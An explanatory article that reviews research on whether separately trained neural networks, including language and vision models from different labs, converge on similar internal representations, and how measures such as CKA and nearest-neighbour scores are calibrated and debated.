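# Do neural networks from different labs converge on the same representations?

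## How to tell whether two networks represent things alike

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, transforms that list layer by layer, and computes its answer from the final list. The list at each layer is that layer's *representation* of the input. Labs train their networks separately, on different data and from different random starting values, so two networks need not represent the same photograph in related ways. But researchers have reported similarities between separately trained networks since the mid-2010s.

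In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues make the boldest claim about these similarities, that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Critics reply that the agreement is coarse and depends on how it is measured. Most of the dispute concerns models trained on different kinds of data, or *modalities*, such as text, images or audio. Whether models of the same kind from different developers, such as two rival companies' chatbots, represent things alike is a separate question. It matters to anyone who hopes that one company's model will catch another's errors, since models that represent everything alike might also make the same mistakes. Answering either question first requires deciding what "alike" means.

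### Comparing relations instead of neurons

Each number in a representation is the output of one artificial neuron. Two networks can't be compared by matching their neurons in order, because that order is arbitrary. If you swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, the network computes exactly the same thing. The layers of two networks may also differ in width, and a feature that one network represents with a single neuron may be spread across fifty in the other. As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) put it in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, no shared coordinate system exists, so there is nothing to correlate.

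We can compare how two networks relate inputs to each other without knowing what any neuron in either network stands for. For example, we can check whether both place a photograph of a cat nearer to a dog than to a lorry. A network's *kernel* is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, as that network represents them. Huh and colleagues calculate each entry as an inner product, multiplying the network's lists of numbers for the two inputs term by term and adding up the results. A thousand inputs give a table of a thousand rows and a thousand columns, however many neurons the layer has. *Representational similarity* is how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs.

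The same method works for models that take different kinds of input. Researchers give many photographs to an image model and their captions to a text model. The result is two tables where matching rows come from a photograph and its caption.

### Centered kernel alignment

The best-known score for comparing two kernels is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. Let X hold the outputs of one layer of network A, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the outputs of a layer of network B for the same inputs. Subtract from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

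||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| ||YᵀY||)

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals a sum over all pairs of inputs, in which each entry of A's kernel multiplies the corresponding entry of B's. The denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. In effect, CKA treats the two kernels as two long lists and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means that the kernels are identical up to an overall factor.

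Any such score depends on a choice of which differences to ignore. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling of the representation space, neither of which changes the relative distances between inputs. Rotation here includes reflection, so CKA also ignores the order in which neurons are numbered. Another reason to ignore rotation is that, if the random starting weights favour no direction, the usual training procedure is as likely to produce a given representation as a rotated copy of it.

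Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignore many more differences between networks. CCA finds weighted combinations of neurons in each network whose outputs correlate as strongly as possible. In its basic form, the result stays the same under every invertible linear map, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold and shrinks others almost to zero. One argument for this tolerance is that the next layer can undo any such map, so the network's behaviour need not change.

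Kornblith and colleagues rejected scores that ignore every invertible linear map, partly because of a short theorem. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, and the inputs' representations are linearly independent, such a score gives the same result for every representation that meets these conditions. For example, if three inputs produce linearly independent vectors in a layer of three neurons, an invertible linear map can turn them into any other three independent vectors, so the score is the same for both arrangements. This matters in practice because some layers in image networks have more neurons than the training set has examples.

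Their other objection was that scale carries information. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions along which their representations vary most. A score unaffected by stretching is the same for two networks that match only in these directions as for two that match only in the directions of least variation.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network, and counted the match as correct if the two layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA was correct in 99.3% of cases. Linear regression, which predicts the neurons of one network from those of the other, was correct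 in 45.4%, and the best variant of CCA in 15.1%. The gap was much smaller in Transformers, the design behind today's language models, where every measure did reasonably well.

Wider networks had more similar representations, with CKA scores approaching 1 as width grew. Early layers reached this level at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, had similar early layers but not similar later ones. Two CIFAR-10 networks shared only about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes, in a 64-neuron layer near the output. These results come from small classifiers that one team built to nearly the same recipe, which is a much easier case than models from different labs, and easier still than a text model and an image model.

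### Neighbours, distances and stitches

Huh and colleagues also started with CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend towards agreement, even between models of the same modality. They switched to a *mutual nearest-neighbour score* because CKA counts every pair of inputs, and the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. For each input, the new score compares the k nearest inputs in network A with the k nearest in network B and calculates what share the two lists have in common. It then averages that share over all inputs. To compare text with images, they set k to 10 and used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Their reason for switching is sound, but it means that their main evidence for convergence rests on a looser measure of agreement than the one they tried first.

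A nearest-neighbour score means little without k, the number of neighbours compared, and n, the number of inputs, because even unrelated representations share some neighbours by chance. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours, so each of A's k choices has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among B's, and this fraction is the expected score. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.0098, and Koepke and colleagues (2026) give the same figure in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With a million inputs and the same k, it falls to about 0.00001. If k covers all the other inputs, every pair of networks scores 1.

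*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, came into machine learning from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with one another and with models. For each network, the analyst computes the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' distances, usually by rank. The analyst has to choose the distance measure and the type of correlation, whereas CKA fixes both.

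*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another through a small trained adapter. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are interchangeable, apart from differences the adapter can correct. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, obtained high accuracy in small networks even when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in the other. They suspect that the adapter produces a representation that yields the right answers but differs from the one the second network normally receives. A successful stitch is therefore better evidence that information is present and usable than that the two networks arrange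 it alike.

### Six points on a line

A small example shows how far these scores can diverge. Let each network represent six items by a single number.

| Item | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

In both networks, a and b are each other's nearest neighbours, as are c and d, and e and f. The mutual nearest-neighbour score at k = 1 is therefore 1, the maximum, compared with a chance level of 0.2.

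CKA is computed after subtracting the mean, which is 10.5 in both networks. The products of the two networks' centered values add up to 201.5, and the squares of the centered values add up to 401.5 in each network. Because each network has only one neuron, linear CKA is (201.5 / 401.5)², or about 0.25. RSA with a rank correlation gives about 0.32. Even the neighbour score drops to 0.5 at k = 2, where chance alone would give 0.4.

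Suppose that a and b are cats, c and d are dogs, and e and f are lorries. Networks A and B group these items identically but arrange the groups differently. The dogs are between the cats and the lorries in A, while the cats are between the dogs and the lorries in B. Whether A and B have "the same representation" depends on whether one cares about the grouping or the arrangement.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible meanings of "alike" by strength in *From Plato to Aristotle*. If all distances between inputs match in two networks, so does the order of those distances from shortest to longest, and if the order matches, every input has the same nearest neighbours in both. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA without changing any input's nearest neighbours. Evidence of shared neighbours is therefore not enough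 to show shared geometry.

### Which score to believe

The choice of similarity score can reverse a conclusion, even when two networks differ only in their random start. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared pairs of such networks, all versions of the language model BERT. On one widely used variant of CCA, the seventh layers of the two networks were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. By that measure, a new random start changes a representation more than many layers of processing do. On CKA, however, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers 4 or 10.

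CKA failed a different test, run by Ding and colleagues. They deleted the principal components of a representation one by one, starting with the smallest. The CKA distance between the original and the reduced representation exceeded the ordinary distance between networks trained from two random starts only after they had removed 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the representation had fallen from 80% to 63% on a task where guessing gives 50%. CKA is insensitive to this loss because the few largest components outweigh all the rest in its formula. A classical alternative, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It performed the most consistently across their tests, though it was seldom the best on any one of them.

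Their results also cast doubt on the premise that networks with different random starts should count as alike. A hundred copies of BERT, whose final training used different random seeds, performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately tricky ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The similarity scores, computed only on ordinary sentences, reflected some of this variation, and CKA reflected the least. On harder tests, where the random seed of the first training phase also varied, no measure predicted the differences well. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two networks will fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

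In a broader comparison, *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 measures through six tests and found no overall winner. One test, for instance, checks whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score, did best overall for image models. Each test compares networks within one domain, so the rankings don't directly show which measure to use when comparing a text model with an image model, the kind of comparison that most of the argument about convergence concerns.

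The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski studied how speech models represent vowels. Phoneticians know how vowels are arranged acoustically, independently of any model, and trained models matched that arrangement better than simple acoustic features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Comparing a different set of the same number of vowels changed this gap by 0.146 on average.

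A raw similarity score also has no natural zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater network width or depth can by itself inflate similarity scores. In the vowel study, the trained speech models scored about 0.90 against the acoustic reference, while untrained networks of the same design still scored 0.50.

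## The case that networks converge on one model of reality

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data and for different purposes. It also holds that they converge on a statistical model of reality, meaning a model of which events in the world tend to occur together. Huh and colleagues take the name from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them recovers the structure of the world that produced them.

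Networks could become more alike without modelling the world any better. For example, if they all learn from the same data, they may just get better at capturing its quirks, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out. This explanation is less plausible for networks trained on different data, and even less plausible if one learns from text and the other from images, which is why comparisons between modalities are so important to the argument.

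### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models with one another. They counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model solved, meaning it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then gave every model the same 1,000 photographs of places and calculated mutual nearest-neighbour scores. Models that solved more tasks were more alike, with the strongest forming a tight cluster and the weak ones varying much more.

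The sample of models was lopsided, however. Of the 78 models, 61 were ResNets, an older design, and most of these were small networks trained on one of several dozen special-purpose image datasets, some synthetic. One had random weights. Part of the trend may therefore reflect a difference between general-purpose models and networks trained only on unusual images, which is less interesting than convergence among strong models from different labs.

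"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models from three families, which were given Wikipedia captions, with image models trained in five different ways, which were given the matching pictures. Nobody knows in advance which layers of a text model and an image model should match, so the paper compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the neighbours it gave a caption overlapped with those the image models gave the matching picture, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also matched language models more closely. Scores were higher for CLIP, an image model that had learned from captioned pictures, and fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification. Some of the upward trend may be spurious, because Gröger and colleagues found that bigger networks can score higher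 for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether this was strong similarity obscured by noise or poor similarity with major differences left to explain. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the field considered the hypothesis obvious and the other half considered it obviously wrong.

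Some of the gap may be due to the captions, since a short caption omits most of what a picture shows. To test this, Huh and colleagues took images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model summarise the descriptions at several lengths. The longer the summary, the more similar the text and image representations were. Language models whose representations were closer to those of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But similarity and test scores could both rise with general ability, so this doesn't show that more similar representations cause better answers.

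The pattern may extend beyond text and images. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a comparison of scientific models of matter in which the models that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to the best model's.

### Why networks might become alike

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence, starting with the number of tasks a network must perform. A network that only has to tell cats from lorries can rely on size, colour or wheels. If it must also identify breeds, count animals and judge distances, most of these shortcuts stop working, and fewer representations suit every task. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet involves a huge number of tasks, so very few representations should suit them all.

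Larger networks may also converge more than small ones. Suppose each training goal has one best representation. Small networks of different designs may be unable to compute it, so each will end up with its own approximation. Large networks can all come close to it. This can explain convergence between models with different training goals only if the best representation is nearly the same for each goal.

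But a large network can also produce the same answers in more ways than a small one, which could make large networks less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple solutions, and that this bias grows with network size. Engineers deliberately add some of this bias, for instance by penalising large weights, but networks seem to favour simple solutions even without it.

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) proved that training can have this effect in a very simple case, deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. When two such networks of different widths and depths are trained on different data by the standard method of stochastic gradient descent, every layer of one learns the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally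 well lack this property, so the agreement must come from the training method and not from the task alone. Practical networks are not linear, so the proof doesn't carry over to them directly.

Huh and colleagues also mention the possibility that models become alike because their makers have similar habits. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Networks might converge for these reasons, which would not show that they are converging on a model of reality.

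### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues specify what a "statistical model of reality" could be by analysing an idealised world of separate events. Each event can appear in several modalities, so "red" may appear as a red patch in an image or as the word "red" in a text. They then consider a *contrastive learner*, a network that learns to distinguish genuine pairs of observations, which occurred close together, from random pairs. It assigns a vector to each observation and estimates the log odds that a pair is genuine as the inner product of the two vectors.

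The correct estimate depends on the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together within a short window, and P(a) P(b) is what that probability would be if a and b were independent.

Suppose red and orange each appear in 10% of windows, and appear together in 4%. If they were independent, they would appear together in only 1%. The ratio is 4, so their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. If the learner sees equal numbers of genuine and random pairs, the odds that a red-orange pair is genuine are 4 to 1. Now suppose blue also appears in 10% of windows, but together with red in only 0.5%. The PMI of red and blue is log 0.5, or about −0.69. A perfectly trained learner gives the three colours vectors whose inner products, which make up its kernel, equal the PMIs plus a constant that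 is the same for all pairs.

The calculation is the same for every modality, as long as events and observations correspond one to one. Red and orange patches then appear together as often as the words "red" and "orange" do. A learner that sees only images and one that reads only text both arrive at a PMI of 1.39 for this pair, and their kernels match.

The argument fails if observations lose information. If a language had one word for both red and orange, that word would appear in 16% of windows, and the text learner would have a single vector where the image learner has two. Real captions and photographs often lose information in this way. The word "apple" doesn't specify whether the apple is red or green, and Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that, in such cases, the information the two modalities share limits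 how similar their representations can become.

The derivation also requires the PMI values to meet a fairly strict smoothness condition, because not every table of numbers can be written as inner products of vectors. It applies to contrastive learners, but most language models learn by predicting the next word. Huh and colleagues describe the analysis as a starting point for a fuller theory.

They did find some support for it in real data. They counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used PMI to measure how similar the colours were. The resulting arrangement of colours roughly matched human colour perception. So did the arrangement they obtained from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Colour is a favourable case, though, because three dimensions are enough to describe it and most of the people who wrote the training texts could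 see.

### A theorem and its conditions

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves convergence for a different family of networks, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from *positive pairs*, inputs that its designers treat as two views of the same thing. Training moves the representations of each pair closer together, while an extra term in the loss prevents the network from giving every input the same vector.

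The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, perfectly trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if one is trained only on images and another only on text. The world must have a finite number of states, and each modality must depict every state without losing information. The positive pairs must connect the same states, equally often, in every modality. The best solution to the training problem must also be unique except for rotation. The result follows because a lossless modality only relabels the states of the world, so the image and text networks have the same training problem under different labels, and therefore the same best solution up to a rotation.

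Uniqueness is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee. Balestriero and LeCun proved it for JEPAs whose dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, provided that the directions the network keeps agree more strongly across positive pairs than any direction it leaves out. They did not prove it for the variant they used in their experiments. The theorem does not apply if the positive pairs differ between modalities, but a second result limits how far apart the representations can be, depending on the size of the mismatch.

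Networks can agree with each other without representing the world accurately. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves that, for the same variant, the best solution recovers the hidden variables that generate the observations, up to a rotation, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution. Real data may not meet this condition.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the usual training method for language models, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), is an inefficient route to convergence. They show that this method has the form of a JEPA whose positive pairs consist of the beginning of a document and its continuation. Both parts share the author's wording and style as well as the subject, whereas two independent descriptions of a scene share only the scene. A network trained this way should therefore devote some of its representation to wording and style, which have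 no counterpart in a photograph. This inference is heuristic, since their theorems don't strictly cover language models.

One test compared text networks of the same size, trained on texts that accompany web images. One of them, a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), used different descriptions of the same image as positive pairs. After 21.6 million training samples, its alignment score with the vision network DINOv2 was 0.109 on the Wikipedia benchmark from 2024. A network trained on next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million samples, 42 times as many, but no earlier stage of that run was scored, so it may have reached this level sooner. After 900 million samples, the JEPA scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters, scored 0.154.

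The comparison with Qwen is not entirely fair. An AI captioner that could see the images wrote two of the three texts for each image, so visual information reached the JEPA indirectly. Without the captioner's texts, a JEPA scored 0.060 instead of 0.107. The comparison with next-token prediction is fairer, because both networks learned from the same texts.

These findings make convergence more credible in principle, but they also suggest that scale alone is a poor explanation for it. What a network learns depends on which inputs its training treats as equivalent. DINOv2, for example, learned partly by matching different crops of the same photograph. In another of Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, DINOv2 was more similar to an image network trained on crops of single video frames (a score of 0.144) than to one trained on different frames of the same video (0.132). Similar training, as well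 as a shared world, can make two networks resemble each other.

### Swapping representations between language models

There is more direct evidence for models of the same kind from different developers. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model can use another's representation in place of its own. A model normally completes the prompt "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The Stanford researchers took a second model's representation of "France", converted it, and inserted it where the first model had represented "Germany". They counted the transfer as a success if the first model then answered "Paris".

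The conversion is a rotation with a single scaling factor:

z′ = m_B + sR(z − m_A)

Here z is the donor's representation, m_A and m_B are the average representations in the donor and the recipient, R is the rotation and s is the scaling factor. For each pair of models, Cheng and colleagues calculated R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew, then tested the conversion on other facts. They used 20 pairs from 12 models in eight families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

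The median success rate was 41% with a representation converted from another network and 55% with the recipient's own representation of "France", so the converted one worked about three quarters as well. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. More flexible conversions seldom helped. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can also stretch the space, was significantly better than the rotation in one pair and significantly worse in 11.

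Models from the same family matched only slightly better than models from different families, even though models from the same developer often share training data and methods. The median rate, calculated from the published figures for individual pairs, is 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the 11 pairs across families. The highest rate, 46%, was for a cross-family transfer from GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, to Llama-3.1-8B. However, that Llama model was the donor or the recipient in ten of the 11 cross-family pairs, so the figures are weak evidence of how well other families match one another.

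Conversions could also be chained. Converting from model A to model C through model B retained a median of 99% of the accuracy of a direct conversion. Cheng and colleagues also tested facts that a model had stored but failed to recall. A converted representation from another model elicited the right answer for 18% of them, while EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026) reports at most 1.1% for controls.

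The experiment is good evidence that the 12 models represent simple facts in compatible ways. That is much weaker than the conclusion Trask (2026) draws from it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, that labs are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI. The experiment tested only factual recall, and its main results cover only facts that both models being compared already knew. The models had openly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading companies' much larger systems. All 12 were language models whose training texts probably overlapped heavily, so the experiment can't show whether the compatibility comes from the world the texts describe or just from the shared text.

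### Translation without paired examples

Plato's Key needs facts that both models have learned in order to calculate the rotation. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed no shared examples in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They studied text-embedding models, which convert a passage into a single vector, typically for use in search. Their method, vec2vec, takes vectors that two models produced from different texts and learns a common space into which it can translate both sets. Without matching texts, it has to rely on the overall shape of each set, so it can succeed only if the shapes are alike.

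The translated vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the target model's own vectors (they had high cosine similarity). This held for models with different designs, sizes and training data. Translation creates a security risk, because someone who steals a database of vectors can translate them and infer sensitive information about the original documents.

Translation without pairs also works between images and text, to a degree. Balestriero and LeCun applied a method by Schnaus and colleagues to match DINOv2 with several text networks, using photographs from one half of a collection and captions from the other. They used the match to classify new pictures into 100 categories. The correct category was among the top five guesses 64% of the time with their JEPA and 48% with the language model Qwen3-8B, compared with 5% by chance. A next-token network trained on the same texts as the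 JEPA reached only 20%. The photographs and captions came from the same collection, so they covered similar scenes in similar proportions. Matching by shape would probably be harder if the two models had been given samples of different parts of the world.

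## The case that the agreement is coarse and differences persist

Most critics accept that separately trained networks have something in common, but they dispute how detailed the agreement is and whether it grows as models improve. Some also doubt that agreement between networks, however close, would reveal anything about reality.

### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which bigger networks can score higher without having learned anything in common. The first is through wider layers. Suppose the outputs of two layers are independent random numbers. Each neuron in one layer will still correlate slightly with each neuron in the other, because the number of inputs is finite. CKA squares these accidental correlations before adding them up, so they can't cancel out, and wider layers have more of them. If both layers have d neurons and there are n inputs,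 CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for layers of 128 neurons and 0.5 for layers of 1,024. The effect is usually smaller in real layers, whose outputs vary mostly along a few directions. Width has little effect on the mutual nearest-neighbour score, since its chance level doesn't depend on width.

Depth also raises scores if researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. With more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

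Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and computing the score again. Shuffling leaves each network's representations intact and destroys only the correspondence between them. After a few hundred shuffles, they take as a threshold, τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. An observed score s then becomes the calibrated score

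max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For example, if s is 0.4 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.2. Any score at or below 0.25 becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. If researchers report the highest score over all pairs of layers, they must also take the highest score from each shuffle. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the highest score leaves some of the inflation.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the design of the 2024 experiment. The correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. A variant of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no similarity after calibration. The models thus increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are.

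Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about how things relate to one another. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation. The correlation of 0.45 may reflect a weak trend in CKA, but it is hard to tell with only 12 language models.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that random numbers are a good guide to the effect of width. They treat a representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. Wider layers let these directions be closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less and two wide networks may really be more alike. This plausibly explains some of the rise in raw scores, but it doesn't undermine calibration, because the threshold comes from shuffling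 the networks' actual representations.

Their model may also explain the Aristotelian pattern. Two inputs are neighbours if they share many attributes, which depends only on the inputs. The distance between them also depends on how much weight a network gives each attribute, which can vary with the network's design and training.

### Neighbours without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing CKA with the nearest-neighbour score changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If the trend disappears only under CKA, the cause could be either its global scope or its dependence on exact distances.

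They therefore devised a score that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each network, they find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance after calibration, and larger models generally scored higher.

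You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length. Under a rule that gives about two fifths of full credit when the lengths differ by 10%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original level and the tree score to 35%. Some drop is inevitable, so the more informative result is that the rise in scores with model size flattened as the rule became stricter. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

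However, the tree partly reflects local structure, because it always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the earlier example of six points on a line, the two networks arrange the groups in a different order but still share three of five links, all between nearest neighbours. Across the 204 pairs, the tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968, so they may be measuring much the same thing. The evidence is stronger for shared neighbourhoods than for a shared global arrangement.

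### A larger pool makes a finer test

Even the neighbourhoods may match only roughly. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues took the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, shared 13.5% of their 10 nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

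A larger pool makes the test finer because each model can find closer matches. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so both models will match it to those. Among millions of candidates, the two models can reasonably differ. The image model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the text model's may be a caption about the same type of car.

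Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 candidates, but less than a millionth of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the pool, keeping it at 1%, the score held steady. The two models therefore agree about broad groups of inputs, however many inputs there are. The neighbourhoods that survived calibration in Gröger and colleagues' work also covered about 1% of the pool, so Koepke and colleagues consider them coarse too.

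The trend towards greater similarity also weakened among newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* examined 55 language models, including many newer and stronger than those in the 2024 study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the earlier upward trend, which predicted their similarity to the vision model DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average similarity would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Using a fixed vision model in each comparison may have limited the scores, but all four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result.

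### The same-modality ceiling

Pairs of models of the same modality scored much higher in the large pools, between 0.35 and 0.62. They included DINOv2 and CLIP, which come from different developers, but also two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which come from the same one. The collapse between images and text is therefore not an automatic result of using more data.

The similarity between two good models of the same modality, called the *same-modality ceiling*, is a useful benchmark for the similarity between models of different modalities. Koepke and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Longer captions made text and image representations more similar, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Missing detail in the captions therefore seems to explain only part of the gap between text-image similarity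 and the ceiling.

The size of the remaining gap depended on the score. Image-text pairs reached 83–92% of the ceiling for image models on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA. CKA gives most weight to the few directions of greatest variation, where the modalities agree best. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three most important directions of each representation, RSA between images and text was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models within each modality ordered the smaller directions consistently, so those directions were not just noise.

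However, disagreement between the modalities doesn't simply increase as the distinctions become finer. In one of their results, image-text pairs reached 77–85% of the ceiling within a single class, closer than they did across all images.

The comparison among language models is the most relevant to the question about different labs. Six language models from several families ordered the captions within a class almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. By this measure, language models show almost none of the disagreement with each other that exists between text and image models.

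Some of that similarity may come from the words themselves, because all six models read the same captions. Two models can score very high before either has done any real processing. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small language models from different builders. Average RSA in the first layer, which only looks up a stored vector for each piece of text, was 0.90 on one set of texts and 0.93 on another. It was about 0.65 in the final layer.

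### What architecture changes

A network's design can affect the geometry of its representations even when its solution to a task stays the same. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and update an internal state, on each of three small tasks. The networks' representations clustered according to design, and a trained network could resemble an untrained network of the same design more than a trained network of a different design.

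One task required the networks to remember three values, each either −1 or +1. The networks typically developed eight stable states, one for each combination, and the pattern of transitions between these states was very similar across designs. CKA and related scores reflected the differences in geometry but not this shared method of solving the task.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found less influence from design in a study of image models. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, they gave 162 models 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every image a weight. For example, one dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things. They measured how universal each dimension was by matching it with a counterpart in each of the other models and averaging the similarity,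 after correcting for chance.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on the same model typically reach 0.84. Human raters could interpret nearly all of the most universal dimensions, which mostly captured kinds of object, but found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. These model-specific dimensions still contributed as much to each model's table of similarities as the universal ones did, so the shared dimensions are only part of how each model arranges images.

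Mahner and colleagues found that neither architecture, training objective nor training data accounted for which dimensions were universal. But some of their comparisons involved only nine to twelve models, so they could have missed moderate effects. Among 25 networks of the same design, the training task mattered a good deal. Object and scene recognition produced more universal dimensions than tasks such as removing noise. A network trained only on faces also scored lower on universality than similar networks trained on varied objects.

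They also found almost no correlation between universality and a model's size or ImageNet accuracy, which counts against the idea that better models are more alike. Their sample covers a wider range of designs than most studies of convergence, but ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure of ability.

Among language models, transformers and state-space models such as Mamba differ especially sharply in design. A transformer can look back at any earlier word, while Mamba compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Gabriel and colleagues measured how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models. On their first set of texts, pairs of transformers agreed 39% of the time and pairs that included Mamba 23%, compared with 0.6% by chance. But after the researchers rotated all five models' representations into a common space, they could match new texts between any two models with at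 least 77% accuracy, compared with 3% by guessing.

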